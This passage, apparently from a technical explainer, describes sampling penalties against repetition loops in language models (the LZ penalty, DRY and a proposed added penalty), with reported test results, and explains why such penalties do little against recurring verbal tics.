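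Some newer penalties apply to repeated sequences instead of single tokens. The LZ penalty of Ginart and colleagues is based on a family of file compression methods that replace a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy. For each possible next token, the software calculates how many extra bits the compressed text would need to add that token. It then adds α times this number to the token's logit, which makes tokens that continue a repetition less likely relative to the others.

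- A token that doesn't appear in the last 512 tokens gets about 17 bits, for a vocabulary of 128,000.
- A token that appears there but doesn't continue the current repetition gets the base-2 logarithm of its distance, which is at most about 9 bits.
- A token that continues the repetition gets between −1 and 0 bits.

Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty with an α of 0.15 on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. On science and mathematics questions, it reduced degenerate repetition to practically zero, even at a temperature of 0, without lowering scores. The older repetition penalty, at its best setting, still left repetition rates of up to about 4% at low temperatures. The LZ penalty slowed generation by at most 0.55%. Ginart and colleagues expect the LZ penalty to interfere when a user asks for repetition.

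This result seems to conflict with the locking condition. With an α of 0.15, the LZ penalty's adjustments to any two tokens can differ by at most about 2.7, so under greedy decoding it can't stop a loop whose next token is more than about 15 times as likely as any other. In the models that Chen and Wang tested, the typical odds of continuing after 200 copies were at least 400 to 1. The penalty probably works because even a small one can break a repetition early, before the model's preference for it has grown. Switching the penalty on in the middle of a long loop would test this.

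DRY, the penalty that *Don't Repeat Yourself* evaluates, grows much faster. If the last M tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed that passage loses

0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

at the default settings, provided that M is at least 2. A match of ten tokens gives a penalty of about 70, enough to end almost any loop. To protect formatting, however, a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and DRY never penalizes these marks themselves.

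Chen and Wang found that this exception limits the penalty on some loops. If the longest stretch of a loop without such a mark has g tokens, the match can never exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the loop repeats. The penalty stops growing at 4.3 for g = 6 and at 13.1 for g = 8. Loops made of short lines, dialogue or data records often have stretches this short.

To test this, they inserted a colon after every few tokens in the same passages. Of the texts that top-p sampling locked, DRY left 61% locked at g = 6 and 0.2% at g = 8. With semicolons, which don't interrupt a match, DRY unlocked every text. In ordinary generation with six models, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had a g of at most 7.

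The proposed solution adds a second penalty to DRY. The new penalty triples each further time the same continuation follows the same 24 tokens, regardless of punctuation. In 1,800 attempts at structured text by five models, DRY left 150 loops that ran to the length limit, and the combined version left none. Like DRY alone, the combination lowers accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often reuse expressions. The new penalty alone restored the original accuracy and left one loop that ran to the limit. When users asked for exact repetition, DRY cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the new penalty.

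### The limits of sampling penalties for tics

These penalties are based on the claim that generation sustains a pattern, and they work best when the repetition is exact. But a tic usually recurs with some of its words changed. If a response already contains "isn't just a herb", DRY finds no match when the next sentence reaches "isn't". By the time it penalizes a word, the template has already started, so the penalty may change only the ending.

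A repetition penalty does nothing to prevent the first occurrence of a tic. In the worked example, training multiplies the odds of a first tic by about 59, and the penalty leaves that whole increase in place. If a penalty of 2 could detect the tic whenever the previous sentence also had one, the share of sentences with the tic would fall from 85% to 53%, still far above the original 1.2%.

Many tics, such as opening with "Okay", may appear only once in a response, so software that examines each response separately finds nothing to penalize. Fixing these tics requires changing the reward, the training examples or the instructions, as OpenAI did for the goblin tic.
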